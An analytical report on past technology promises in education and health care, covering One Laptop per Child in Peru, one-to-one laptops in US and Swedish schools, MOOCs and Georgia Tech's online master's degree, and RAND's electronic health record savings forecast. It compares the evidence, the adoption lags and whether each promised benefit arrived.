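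The study gives weaker evidence that the laptops did harm. In an average year, 86.9% of pupils in the control schools moved up a grade, and the share was one percentage point lower in the laptop schools. Pupils in the laptop schools were also about two points less likely to finish primary school on time, though just as many finished eventually. Testing many outcomes will produce a few apparent effects by chance, so statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025) explains that, after such a correction, the result on moving up a grade only just passes a lenient threshold, and the result on finishing primary school on time does not pass it.

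### Why the laptops did not raise scores

In 2013 the researchers surveyed teachers and pupils in 140 of the schools. The results, reported in a working paper (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), show which step between access to laptops and better outcomes failed.

By the end of 2009, the laptop schools had about one laptop per pupil, but use in the classroom rose much less than access. Teachers in the control schools reported using computers for 3.7 hours a week, and teachers in the laptop schools reported only 0.8 hours more. The government had planned a 40-hour training course for teachers in the laptop schools. In the control schools, 28% of teachers had had some training, and the share in the laptop schools was 35 percentage points higher, but teachers there were no better at using the laptops, ordinary computers or the internet.

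Pupils used the laptops more at home, and the increase was clearest for entertainment. They became much better at operating the laptop, by about 0.4 SD. Their skill with ordinary computers rose by only 0.17 SD, which could be due to chance, and their skill with the internet, which few of the schools had, did not improve. Pupils did no better overall on tests of abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and mental speed. The researchers had tested several of the skills that defenders of school laptops often say standardised tests miss. They found a clear gain only in the skill most closely tied to the device.

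The government began sending some laptops to the control schools in 2011, and by 2019 those schools had about 0.4 laptops per pupil. From 2014, machines in the laptop schools were also breaking or going missing. Both changes narrowed the difference in access, which makes any benefit harder to detect. If gains rose in proportion to laptops per pupil, and the difference had been only 0.6 laptops per pupil in every year, the largest maths gain consistent with the data would be 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.08 SD, for one laptop per pupil. That is still below the median for education trials. The real difference was larger in the early years, and *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings hold when only those years are analysed.

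### Internet access, and when an early null result misleads

Peru also connected its schools to the internet, with different results. In *Dynamic Impacts of School-Based Internet Access on Student Learning*, Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho (2023) found small gains at first that grew with each new group of second-graders. According to the working paper, Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone (2021), scores were 0.028 SD higher in maths and 0.018 SD higher in reading a year after connection than just before it, and 0.111 SD and 0.063 SD higher after five years. The exam tests different children each year, so the growth suggests that schools got better at using the connection, not that individual pupils benefited more the longer they were online.

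The researchers had scores from 23,318 primary schools between 2007 and 2016. The government gave priority to larger schools rather than choosing at random, so the researchers compared each school's scores before and after its connection with those of schools that got the internet later or not at all, and adjusted for the number of computers per pupil. Scores had been flat in the three years before connection, which makes it less likely that the schools were already improving. However, schools that were still offline in 2020 fell behind during the period. If they did so for reasons unrelated to the internet, the comparison overstates the growing gain.

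Schools changed their staffing as the gains grew. By the fifth year after connection, schools were 30% more likely to have a teacher with formal training in computing, and pupils in the area reported using the internet 50% more. Lakdawala and colleagues compare these changes to the complementary investments that firms made alongside computers.

A small study can miss an early gain. In one study, access to technology raised maths scores by an estimated 0.069 SD, with a standard error of 0.056. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.04 SD to a gain of 0.18 SD. The estimate is therefore not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a gain well above the median. The internet study had a standard error of about 0.01 SD, so it could detect an effect less than half as large.

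A forecaster who reads an early null result should first check whether the top of the confidence interval lies above the gain that would justify the cost. If it does, the study has not ruled out a worthwhile gain. The forecaster should then check whether the other changes needed for the technology to help are under way. Teachers in the Peruvian laptop schools were no more skilled after four years, so there was little reason to expect a late gain, and none came. In the connected schools, the staff was changing, and the gain grew.

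The laptop and internet results are not fully comparable, because the two studies covered different kinds of school. The laptop trial took place in small, poor, rural schools, while the schools that the government connected to the internet were mostly larger and better equipped. Internet access also does not always raise scores. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?* describes a randomized trial in Lima in which home internet made children more proficient online but had no significant effect on maths or reading. The researchers measured this after only nine months, so a slow gain is possible there too.

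### Laptops in American schools

Maine started the first statewide laptop programme in America in 2002, giving laptops to all seventh- and eighth-graders and their teachers. *One-To-One Technology and Student Outcomes* (Hull and Duch, 2017) reports that an evaluation team found eighth-grade writing scores were a third of a standard deviation higher two years after the programme began than before it. That would be a very large effect for an education programme. But the comparison had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the laptops from anything else that raised writing scores in those years.

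A Texas pilot gave laptops to 21 schools for grades six to eight. Maths scores were 0.16 SD higher after two years and 0.20 SD higher after three, while reading scores did not change. The schools ran the programme in different ways, and some restricted taking the laptops home, although most one-to-one programmes are meant to encourage it.

The best-known success was Mooresville, North Carolina, whose school district has roughly 5,800 pupils. The district spent a year testing its network and training teachers, then gave a laptop to every pupil from the fourth grade up between August 2008 and August 2009. Many teachers began assigning video lectures as homework and using class time for exercises. The share of pupils who scored proficient on state tests rose from 73% to 88%, and *The New York Times* presented the district as a model.

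Marie Hull and Katherine Duch then compared Mooresville with neighbouring counties that had no such programme. According to The Hechinger Report's *Putting an ed tech darling in context*, the neighbours' scores had risen by about as much over the first few years, so the laptops did not cause most of the celebrated improvement. But in the 2017 working paper, Mooresville's maths scores were ahead of the neighbours' trend by 0.09 SD in 2010 and 0.17 SD in 2013. Its lead in reading rose to 0.14 SD in 2012 and then halved.

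*New Study Shows 1-to-1 Technology Improves Student Achievement in Math Over Time* (Genota, 2018) summarises the published version, which has lower figures for the later years than the working paper. In the published version, the maths gain is 0.11 SD in the short term and 0.13 SD in the medium term, and the evidence on reading is mixed. People often cite Mooresville to show that school technology needs years to work. Hull made that argument in Education Week (2019), warning against dropping programmes whose first results show no effect. The superintendent recalled no significant change in scores until the end of the third year. But a rise from 0.11 to 0.13 SD supports the argument much less strongly than the near-doubling in the working paper.

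The estimate also depends on whether it accounts for each pupil's score in the previous year. When Hull and Duch included that score, Mooresville's advantage disappeared or shrank to about 0.05 SD, depending on the base year. They prefer their main estimate because a pupil's previous score already reflects earlier years with a laptop. That is a fair reason, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

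Even if the gain is real, a study of one district can't separate the effect of the laptops from the effects of everything else that changed there. Mooresville also changed its curriculum and how it taught, and the superintendent told Genota that the change in teaching had mattered most. Hull and Duch found no gain for the poorest pupils, those who qualified for free school lunches. The programme cost only about $1 per pupil per day, partly because the district cut spending on textbooks and computer labs.

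### Sweden, and why weaker studies found larger effects

Sweden provides a better test of ordinary practice, because many schools there adopted one-to-one computing (a laptop or tablet for every pupil) at different times. Hall and Lundin (2023), in *Teaching, technology and test scores*, surveyed primary schools in 26 municipalities about when they had introduced it and linked the answers to the test results of 56,862 pupils in 270 schools. They used the differences in timing to estimate the effect on sixth-grade scores.

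The study found no effect in maths or English. It found hints of a small gain in Swedish, but these faded once it accounted for pupils' earlier results. Pupils with highly educated parents gained slightly in Swedish and English, and pupils at schools that had received extra money for the devices gained slightly in Swedish. These gains were 0.01 to 0.03 SD per semester. Pupils who got a device had it for two and a half semesters on average, so the total gain would be about 0.03 to 0.08 SD. An earlier study of Swedish grades seven to nine also found no average effect, but pupils from less advantaged homes did worse.

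The Swedish results compare having a personal device with sharing one, since schools without one-to-one programmes usually had plenty of computers. That is the relevant comparison for a district that already has shared computers and is deciding whether to buy one for every child. The results don't show how pupils would have done without any computers.

Hall and Lundin also reviewed other studies with designs strong enough to show cause and effect. In Uruguay, which gave laptops to pupils nationwide, researchers found no effect on reading or maths in primary school, and a later study found no effect on how far pupils went in education. In Catalonia, a secondary-school programme lowered scores in language and maths, especially among boys. The review does not include the evaluations of Maine and Texas.

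| Programme | What researchers compared | Maths | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, grade 8 | Scores before and two years after the start | not reported | +0.33 SD (writing) |
| Texas, grades 6–8 | 21 laptop schools with other schools | +0.20 SD after three years | no effect (reading) |
| Mooresville, grades 4–8 | Change in the district with change in neighbouring counties | +0.13 SD after four to five years | mixed (reading) |
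| Sweden, grade 6 | Change in schools with devices with change in schools still without | no effect | no clear effect |
| Peru, grade 2 | Schools that the lottery assigned to each group | no effect; at most +0.05 SD | no effect; at most +0.03 SD |

Estimated effects are smaller in studies with stronger designs, partly because a before-and-after comparison attributes every improvement over the same period to the laptops. In Mooresville, most of the gain vanished when Hull and Duch added a control group. This is the clearest example because the pupils and laptops were the same in both calculations.

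Two other possible factors are early adoption by schools that were already improving and the tendency of small studies to find larger effects. Hull and Duch cite a Californian study in which only 54 pupils had laptops, and which found that reading improved in the second year.

But the programmes also differed. Mooresville prepared its teachers for a year, whereas teachers in rural Peru had at most a short course and seldom had an internet connection. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the programmes rather than the study designs. The table doesn't show how much, because no one has used a lottery to evaluate a programme as well prepared as Mooresville's.

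The most widely quoted average comes from *Learning in One-to-One Laptop Environments* (Zheng, Warschauer and colleagues, 2016), which collected 96 articles and dissertations on one-to-one programmes. Only 10 of them met the criteria for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. The average gain was 0.16 standard deviations (SD), as *One-to-One Laptop Initiatives Boost Student Scores, Researchers Find* (Doran and Herold, 2016) reported. The gains were 0.17 SD in maths, 0.20 SD in writing and 0.25 SD in science, but the science figure came from two studies.

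Zheng told the reporters that there were too few rigorous studies to give a definitive answer. But Elliot Soloway, a computer scientist who had spent decades studying classroom technology, called the meta-analysis one of those definitive studies that appear every 20 years, and expected schools to use it to justify buying laptops. The Swedish and Catalan studies and the Peruvian follow-up came later, and none found an average gain close to 0.16 SD. A forecaster who relied on the meta-analysis in 2016 would have been much too optimistic about those programmes.

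### Schools that are giving up laptops

The covid pandemic made one-to-one computing normal in the United States. Hall and Lundin cite a survey in which 42% of district leaders said their elementary schools had a device for every pupil when the pandemic began, and 84% said so a year later. Some schools and districts have since restricted devices. *Schools across America are quietly admitting that screens in classrooms made students worse off* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a Kansas middle school that asked its 480 pupils to give up their laptops in December 2025. After an earlier phone ban, pupils had turned to the laptops for games and YouTube. A district in Wexford County, Michigan, banned screens for elementary pupils in 2026. In Pennsylvania, the Canon-McMillan district is ending regular access to devices from kindergarten to the second grade, according to Education Week's *1-to-1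 Computing*. But an Education Week survey found that relatively few schools were cutting back.

These decisions show that some administrators are dissatisfied, but they don't measure what pupils learned. Some of the decisions have more to do with money. Schools in North Carolina spent $448 million of federal pandemic aid on computers and equipment, and have struggled to replace old devices since the aid ran out.

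Falling national test scores, which critics of school laptops also cite, can't show what the laptops did, because pupils acquired smartphones and lost months of normal schooling during the same years. Critics often note, too, that pupils who use computers in class almost every day score lower in international tests than those who almost never do. That may be because computers distract them, or because teachers give weaker pupils more practice on a computer.

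Both supporters and critics of school laptops have used Maine as evidence. In 2005 Negroponte cited the state as proof that laptops work, and critics now cite a 2017 NPR report that its scores had not improved after 15 years of laptops. Neither is strong evidence, because we don't know how Maine's pupils would have done without the laptops. In Burke County, North Carolina, where the school board voted to favour paper, parents and teachers reported better reading within months. Forecasters should treat those accounts as cautiously as the early praise for Mooresville.

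### Has rapid adoption ever worked?

Justin Reich, who studies the history of education technology at MIT, says in *History warns us to beware of AI hype for schools* (2025) that he has never encountered a country, state or municipality that adopted a new digital technology rapidly and "saw durable benefits for their students". He argues that teachers need years to develop new practices, and that pupils and families need years to adjust to them.

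Reich's best example is about teaching methods. When he began teaching pupils to search the web in 2003, experts recommended judging a website by its appearance and contents. Pupils used a list of questions to check whether a page was current, accurate and written by someone with authority. Teachers told them to avoid Wikipedia and to trust addresses ending in .org or .edu over those ending in .com.

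According to Reich, the first peer-reviewed article to demonstrate an effective method for telling true information from false online appeared in 2019. Novices who used the usual techniques did very badly, while experts quickly left the page and looked at what other sources wrote about it, a method now called lateral reading. By 2019, schools had taught the wrong method to millions of pupils over 16 years.

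This complicates the lesson from factories and firms, because training helps only if the trainers know what works, and in the early years of a technology they may not. Reich expects that good evidence on how to teach with chatbots will also take a decade or more to emerge.

Mooresville comes closest to contradicting his claim. The town's school system gave all its older pupils laptops within two school years, and its maths scores were still ahead of the neighbours' trend in the fifth year. The study ended in 2013, so whether this is a true exception depends on whether five years counts as durable, and on how much of the gain came from the laptops. A gain of 0.13 SD in one subject, with none for the poorest pupils, is also modest compared with the district's reputation. It fits Reich's remark in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All* (2026) that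 gains from new school technology are usually modest and go mostly to affluent schools.

The Peruvian internet study is consistent with Reich's claim, because the rollout was slow. The share of public primary schools with a connection rose from 6% to 42% between 2007 and 2020, and each school needed years to get the larger gains. The study does count against the stronger conclusion some readers may draw from his claim, that digital technology never helps schools.

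The lack of known successes is weaker evidence than it seems, because finding a success requires measuring results for years against a good comparison group, and few researchers have done so. Some rapid adopters may have benefited without anyone knowing. However, the large programmes that researchers did study carefully, in Peru and Uruguay, support Reich's claim.

### Verdicts and lags

The lags below are measured from 2009 for Peru, when the laptop schools in the trial reached one laptop per pupil, and from about 2014 for Sweden, when roughly a quarter of pupils in grades four to six had their own device.

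| | One Laptop per Child in Peru | One-to-one devices in rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Dramatically better schooling worldwide (2005) | Lessons adjusted to each pupil and better results, usually with no size or date |
| Speed of adoption | No laptops to one per pupil within about a year in the trial schools | 20% of Swedish pupils in grades 4–6 in 2012, 50% in 2018 |
| Benefit lag | None, because no gain in learning came | None on average in Sweden; up to three years in Mooresville |
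| Evidence lag | About 3 years | About 9 years in Sweden |
| Verdict | Did not arrive | Arrived only under certain conditions |

The evidence lag in Peru was short because the government held the lottery before the laptops went out. The 2012 result ruled out a dramatic improvement, but ruling out a slow one took until the 2024 working paper, 15 years after the trial schools got their laptops. Peru had already bought a million tablets for its schools during the pandemic.

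A forecaster can get a rough base rate by counting the programmes with a sound comparison group. Average scores did not rise appreciably in Peru, Uruguay or Sweden, fell in Catalonia, and rose in maths in Mooresville. These five programmes are a small and uneven sample, limited to those that someone chose to study. But one success in five is a better starting point than the 0.16 SD average, and it suggests that a school system promising higher scores from a new device should have to show what it will do differently from the four programmes that did not raise them.

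## Massive open online courses

Massive open online courses, or MOOCs, delivered teaching directly, whereas laptop programmes gave pupils a machine and left most of the teaching to their schools. They combined recorded lectures by university professors with quizzes and computer-marked assignments, and anyone with an internet connection could join for free. The best-known early providers were Coursera and Udacity, both founded by Stanford professors, and edX, a non-profit venture of Harvard and MIT.

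### What the founders promised

In 2012 Udacity's co-founder, Sebastian Thrun, told *Wired* that job applicants would tout their Udacity degrees within ten years. He also said that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education, and that Udacity could be one of them. Audrey Watters quoted the forecast in Hack Education's *A Future With Only 10 Universities* (2013). She thought it "utterly wrong" and put the number of existing institutions at about 17,000.

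In a June 2012 talk, *What we're learning from online education*, Daphne Koller, who founded Coursera with Andrew Ng, proposed offering the best courses from the best universities to everyone in the world for free (Koller, 2012). She said this would make education "a fundamental human right" and let anyone with ability and motivation get the skills for a better life. Ng's machine learning course usually had 400 students at Stanford, and 100,000 people had registered for the online version. Koller also said that students could use their certificates to get better jobs. She cited Benjamin Bloom's two-standard-deviation gain from tutoring as a target for what computers might achieve, but later trials of tutoring have found much smaller gains.

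By April 2013 Coursera had 3.2 million students, according to Northeastern University's *Education as a basic human right* (2013). Its co-founder Daphne Koller planned that year to attract people who were getting no higher education at all, especially where universities were scarce, and to earn money from the minority who would pay for a certificate.

### The San Jose State pilots

In January 2013 Udacity and San Jose State, a public university in California, began offering three entry-level maths courses online for college credit. Unlike most MOOCs, these came with mentors and a help line. Some of the students were enrolled at the university, but more were outsiders, including 60 from a high school serving poor families.

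*Preliminary Summary SJSU+ Augmented Online Learning Environment Pilot Project* (Firmin, Schiorring and colleagues, 2013) covers 213 students who stayed to the end of the online courses. Only 33% passed with a C or better. Among San Jose State's own students, the rate was 42%. Of these students, 50% passed college algebra online, compared with 76% of students on campus that semester, and 54% passed statistics online, compared with 75% on campus. Besides students from outside the university, the online remedial maths course enrolled only San Jose State students who had already failed it once. Of these repeaters, 30% passed, compared with 34 to 54% of those who repeated the course on campus between 2004 and 2009.

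These groups were small (16 of the university's own students took algebra online), and students were not randomly assigned to a version. Still, the online rates were lower in all three courses, and the remedial maths comparison accounts for the students' earlier failure.

The university paused the courses in July. That month, in *Sebastian Thrun on the Future of Learning*, Thrun told Metz that completion in recent pilots had reached 85%, compared with the usual 4 or 5% in MOOCs. The university similarly reported that 83% of students stayed through the spring courses, but two-thirds of the students whose results Firmin and colleagues analysed had failed.

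Results from a summer round, with 2,091 students and two more courses, looked much better. Junn (2013), in *SJSU Plus*, published these pass rates as the university's provost:

| Course | Campus average, previous six semesters | Online, spring 2013 | Online, summer 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level maths | 45.5% | 23.8% | 29.8% |
| College algebra | 64.7% | 25.4% | 72.6% |
| Statistics | 76.3% | 50.5% | 83.0% |
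| Programming | 67.6% | not offered | 70.4% |
| Psychology | 83.0% | not offered | 67.3% |

The summer courses attracted very different students. Udacity had recruited in poor high schools for the spring but opened the summer courses to everyone. Thrun (2013), in *Update on our SJSU Plus Summer Pilot*, reported that 53% of the summer students already had a post-secondary degree, including 20% with a master's or doctorate. Only 11% were enrolled at a California State University campus. Udacity had also rewritten much of the material, added hints and hired more support staff, so some of the improvement may be real, but the figures can't show how much.

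More students also dropped out. Retention fell from 83% to 60%, which Junn attributed to a more flexible withdrawal policy. The spring pass rates exclude students who withdrew. If the summer rates do too, and retention in statistics was about the same as in the other courses, then about 50% of those who enrolled in summer statistics passed (0.60 × 83%), up from about 42% in spring. Hardly anyone drops the campus course, so counting withdrawals leaves its pass rate near 76%. Under the same assumptions, the pass rate in entry-level maths did not improve.

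By the end of 2013 Thrun had conceded, "We have a lousy product" (quoted in Education International's *MOOCs*). Udacity turned to corporate training. In a critique reposted on Downes.ca, Michael Feldstein blamed Udacity for assuming that high-school students from poor districts needed the same course as university students, with perhaps a little more tutoring.

### Six years of Harvard and MIT courses

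The San Jose pilots tested a few courses, first with a few hundred students and then with a couple of thousand. Justin Reich, who has found no school system that gained lasting benefits from adopting a digital technology quickly, later studied MOOCs on a far larger scale. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) analysed all the courses that Harvard and MIT taught on edX from 2012 to May 2018, covering 565 runs of 261 courses and 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people.

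On average, 52% of those who registered for a course never entered it. The number of new learners peaked at 1.1 million in 2015–16 and then fell by about half. The share of new learners who registered for another course the following year also fell steeply, from 38% of those who joined in 2012–13 to 12% of those who joined in 2015–16. For those who joined in 2016–17, it was 7% according to the article's text, or 9.98% according to its supplementary table.

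The supplementary table also shows the share of participants who passed. "Participants" are people who registered and opened the course, so these rates exclude the half of registrants who never opened it.

| Year | All participants | Said they intended to finish | Paid for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 44.2% |
| 2014–15 | 5.9% | 17.7% | 50.2% |
| 2015–16 | 4.1% | 16.4% | 49.7% |
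| 2016–17 | 4.0% | 16.1% | 56.4% |
| 2017–18 | 3.1% | 15.4% | 46.0% |

Completion rates showed no lasting improvement despite years of investment in course design and research on learning. People who paid were much more likely to finish, but presumably they chose to pay because they were more committed, so the fee may not have been the cause.

In Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's table, countries in the top category of the United Nations' Human Development Index accounted for about 62% of the growth in enrolments and 75% of the growth in certificates between 2012–13 and 2015–16. These shares are too small to support their statement that nearly all the growth came from the world's most affluent countries. The figures for the poorest countries are more damaging to Koller's plan. In 2017–18, countries in the lowest category supplied 3% of enrolments, and their learners earned 298 of the more than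 20,000 certificates.

The providers meanwhile began to charge for material that had been free, and by October 2018 all the major ones had agreed to run online master's degrees for universities. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente conclude that MOOCs mainly serve people who are already well educated.

### The case for the defence

Defenders of MOOCs object to judging them by completion rates. *Meet Me in the Middle* (Joyner, 2022) points out that universities achieve high completion rates partly by choosing whom to admit and by charging enough that only committed students enrol. A free course with no entry requirements also attracts people who are just curious. Someone who watches two lectures on statistics to solve a problem at work counts as a dropout, despite having got what they came for.

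This is a good reason to ignore the 3 to 6% figure. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the 15% rate among people who said they meant to finish, although saying so in a survey requires no commitment. It also doesn't support Koller's plan much, because a person shut out of university usually needs a qualification that employers recognise, and has to finish to get one.

Anant Agarwal, the head of edX, argued in Harvard Magazine's *Will future online education become limited to professional degrees?* that seven years was too short a time to judge the technology. He also cited a survey in which 90% of learners in certificate programmes reported a promotion, a pay rise or a new job as a result. Without a comparison group, such a survey can't show how many would have advanced anyway.

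Levin (2024), a former chief executive of Coursera, gives the fullest defence of MOOCs in *Online Learning & the Transformation of Global Higher Education*. He reports that Coursera had 118 million registered learners at the end of 2022, only 21% of them in North America, so Harvard and MIT's courses may give too narrow a picture of who uses MOOCs. He also describes a study of 1,080 participants in an MIT physics course. Based on tests before and after the course, they learned more than students in traditional lecture courses but less than students in interactive classes. Participants with little education gained as much as those with doctorates. But Levin concedes that unemployed and underemployed learners in government training schemes have not done well with purely independent online study and need regular contact with a teacher or mentor.

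### Georgia Tech's online master's degree

The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from a programme that used the technology of open courses but admitted only students with a bachelor's degree. In spring 2014 the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose computer science department regularly ranks in the American top ten, began teaching its master's degree in the subject online through Udacity's platform. The online degree cost about $7,000, compared with $45,000 for out-of-state students on campus. Teaching assistants marked online students' work to the same standards as on campus.

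In *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?*, Goodman, Melkers and Pallais (2019) asked whether the programme taught people who would otherwise have studied elsewhere. For the first intake, the admissions officer read applications from the highest undergraduate grades down and stopped after finding about 500 people to admit immediately. This put the cut-off at a grade average of 3.26, which no applicant could have known in advance. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off were otherwise alike, but those just above it were about 20 percentage points more likely to get in.

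Applicants just above the cutoff were also about 20 percentage points more likely to enrol in the programme than those just below it, who were no more likely to enrol anywhere else. So almost every extra place went to someone who would not otherwise have taken a degree. The typical online applicant was a 34-year-old mid-career American, whereas the typical campus applicant was 24 and from abroad.

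The programme enrolled nearly 1,200 Americans a year, and 62% of those who started in 2014 were still enrolled two years later. Goodman and colleagues used these figures to estimate that it would produce at least 725 American graduates a year, raising the national total of about 11,000 by roughly 7%. They thought the completion rate would probably be at least 62%. This was slightly optimistic, because Joyner found that 37% to 45% of each intake from 2014 to spring 2019 had dropped out by summer 2021. Unless some of those students return, at most 55% to 63% of each intake will finish.

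When Georgia Tech marked final exams without knowing which students were online, the online students did slightly better, but they may have known more at the start. Goodman and colleagues had no data on earnings, so their study shows that the online program increased education among people who already had degrees, but not how much they benefited from it.

### Do certificates help people find jobs?

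Athey and Palikot (2024), in *The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market*, tested Koller's claim about employers with a randomized experiment. It covered about 880,000 people who had earned Coursera certificates in business or technology between September 2022 and March 2023, and who lived in developing countries or had no college degree. Coursera prompted a random half to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile and let them do it in two clicks.

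The researchers then checked the LinkedIn profiles of about 37,000 of these learners 8 to 12 months later. In the control group, 17.3% had reported a new job. The prompt raised that share by 1.0 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.45. The gain was clearest, at 1.3 points, among the third of learners whom a statistical model had rated least likely to find work.

The prompt increased certificate sharing by only 2.8 percentage points, or 17% over the control group's rate, according to the paper's results section. The abstract misreports the increase as 17 percentage points. If all the extra jobs came from the additional certificates, displaying one raised a person's chance of a new job by 24 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 50 points, so this estimate is of little use in a forecast.

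The estimate was similar for jobs that began at least four months after the prompt, and the prompted learners' profiles were no longer than the others', which suggests that the result was not just due to learners updating their profiles. A more basic limit is that everyone in the experiment had already finished a course, so it measures the value of displaying a certificate but does not measure how much the course taught. Total employment also might not rise if a certificate moves one applicant ahead of another for the same vacancy.

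### From 3 million students to 290 million learners

Coursera and Udemy, a marketplace for online courses, completed a $2.5 billion merger in May 2026. According to Axios' *Coursera, Udemy complete merger to build AI-era skills giant* (2026), the combined company reaches more than 290 million learners and has 18,000 business customers. So far in 2026, someone has enrolled in one of Coursera's generative AI courses every three seconds on average, a pace of about 10 million enrolments a year.

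These numbers measure access and, at most, the start of use. In the Harvard and MIT data, only two or three of every hundred registrations ended in a passing grade. The rate may be higher for courses that employers pay for, but without that rate, no one can tell how many of the 290 million learners gained new skills or better jobs. The company's growth shows that many people and firms want short, job-related courses. Selling them is a viable business, but it differs from the free university education that Koller described.

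### Verdicts and lags

The table does not score Thrun's 50-year forecast, because it is not due until 2062 and predicts the number of institutions rather than a benefit to students. The other promises are scored counting from 2013 for MOOCs, when Coursera passed three million students, and from 2014 for the Georgia Tech degree.

| | Free university courses for people without access | Certificates that lead to jobs | Georgia Tech's online degree |
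|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Education as a human right (2012) | Better jobs for certificate holders (2012) | A top department's degree at under a sixth of the price, for many more students (2013) |
| Speed of adoption | 3.2 million Coursera students within 14 months | Nearly 6 million people in Coursera's entry-level certificate programmes by 2022 | 23,835 students by summer 2021 |
| Benefit lag | None, because the broad opening did not come | Unknown; a small gain by 2023 | Immediate for enrolment; about 3 years to graduate |
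| Evidence lag | About 6 years | About 11 years | About 4 years for enrolment; no result yet on pay |
| Verdict | Did not arrive | Arrived only under certain conditions | Arrived as promised, for access |

The verdict on free courses is about scale, since individuals in poor countries did benefit. Levin would put more weight on Coursera's reach outside North America. But the plan was to open higher education to people shut out of it, and the providers themselves dropped that plan to pursue paying customers.

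Forecasters should be careful about treating Georgia Tech as typical of what online courses can do. Joyner counts more than 50 similar degree programmes. Georgia Tech's has the best evidence, but it was also the first, had a highly ranked department behind it and received about $4 million from AT&T to get started.

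## Electronic health records in the United States

Unlike most promises about online courses, the forecast for electronic health records included a precise figure that could be checked later. In 2005 researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, estimated that computerising American medical records could save more than $81 billion a year. The federal government then heavily subsidised the technology, and in 2013 two other RAND researchers compared the forecast with what had happened.

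An electronic health record (EHR) replaces a patient's paper chart. Most systems also let doctors order drugs and tests on screen, and warn them about allergies and dangerous drug combinations.

### How RAND reached $81 billion

In *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?*, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues (2005) collected reports of savings from clinics and hospitals that had installed such systems. They then scaled the savings up to the whole country, assuming adoption would reach 90% over the 15 years from 2004 to 2018.

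| Source of saving | Yearly saving at 90% adoption |
|---|---|
| Shorter hospital stays | $34.7bn |
| Nurses' time | $13.7bn |
| Drugs prescribed outside hospitals | $11.0bn |
| Tests, scans, transcription, filing and other items | about $18bn |
| Fewer harmful drug reactions | about $4.5bn |

The $81 billion total does not subtract the cost of the systems, estimated at about $7.6 billion a year. It also excludes the roughly $40 billion that better prevention and care of chronic disease could add.

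Hillestad and colleagues called these savings "potential" because they depended on hospitals and doctors adopting systems that could exchange data, using them effectively and changing how they worked. Some of the savings also required hospitals to cut staff or other resources, because saving an hour of a nurse's time lowers spending only if the hospital stops paying for that hour. They warned that providers might use the freed time to improve care instead. They also noted that American health care mostly lacked the conditions that had helped other industries benefit from computers, such as strong competition on cost and quality.

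The most questionable step in RAND's estimate was its treatment of unfavourable evidence. When a study found that a system had saved nothing or had made things worse, the RAND researchers attributed the result to poor or unfinished implementation. For example, they cited a study in which computerised ordering had increased medication errors, and assumed that a carefully redesigned process would avoid the problem. Cerner, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox paid for the work, and Cerner's main business was selling health record systems. An independent committee guided the project, and nothing suggests that the sponsors dictated the result, but they stood to gain from a large figure.

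The forecast also grew as others repeated it. The article's subtitle mentions savings of "$142–$371 billion". The two numbers are separate 15-year totals, the first for doctors' practices and the second for hospitals, though they look like a range. Even *Essays on Health Economics and Technology Adoption* (Agha, 2011), a doctoral thesis critical of such claims, quotes the figures as savings per year.

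### The Congressional Budget Office's objections

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives Congress cost estimates for proposed laws. In May 2008 the CBO's *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* concluded that RAND had significantly overstated the savings. Nextgov's *Feud erupts over forecasts of health IT's long-term costs* (2008) reported that the two organisations were soon criticising each other's analyses in public.

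The CBO's first objection was that RAND had estimated what could happen under favourable conditions, when legislators needed to know the likely outcome. Most American doctors and hospitals were paid for each service, so a doctor who used the new records to avoid repeating a test would save the insurer money and might lose income. The best examples of savings came from organisations such as Kaiser Permanente, which runs both a health plan and its hospitals and so keeps what it saves.

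Leaving out studies with null or negative results also biased the estimate upward, possibly by a great deal. RAND had compared 90% adoption with a scenario in which adoption stayed at its 2004 level for 15 years. Some providers would have bought the systems anyway, so their savings could not be attributed to a new law.

The CBO's criticism of RAND's largest item, shorter hospital stays, was especially damaging. RAND assumed that a stay 10% shorter would cost 10% less. But if computers shorten a stay by speeding up tests and procedures, the hospital still performs all of them. The evidence for shorter stays came from three studies. Two each covered a single hospital and reported reductions of 5% and 30%, and the third used data from 1996, when hospitals were already cutting costs under pressure from insurers.

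Some of the smaller savings were doubtful. About half of doctors worked in practices with fewer than four practitioners, where the person who fetched the charts usually also booked appointments and sent out bills. These practices could not lay anyone off when electronic records replaced paper charts.

### Subsidies and rapid adoption

The HITECH Act, which Congress passed in 2009, offered payments to hospitals and doctors that adopted electronic records. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2017) puts the programme at $27 billion. About $21 billion had gone to hospitals by 2017, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

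The same article describes a study of whether the payments increased adoption. The study compared 4,268 hospitals that qualified for the payments with 851 that did not, such as long-term care and rehabilitation hospitals. Yearly adoption rose from 3.2% to 14.2% among those that qualified and from 0.1% to 3.3% among the others, which implies that the subsidies added about eight percentage points a year. The comparison is imperfect because the ineligible hospitals were a different kind of institution, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the subsidies had an effect.

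Government figures in *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026) show that 9% of hospitals had at least a basic electronic record in 2008, 44% in 2012, 76% in 2014 and 98% in 2018. In 2008, 69% already kept part of their records electronically. RAND's assumption of 90% adoption within 15 years proved correct for hospitals.

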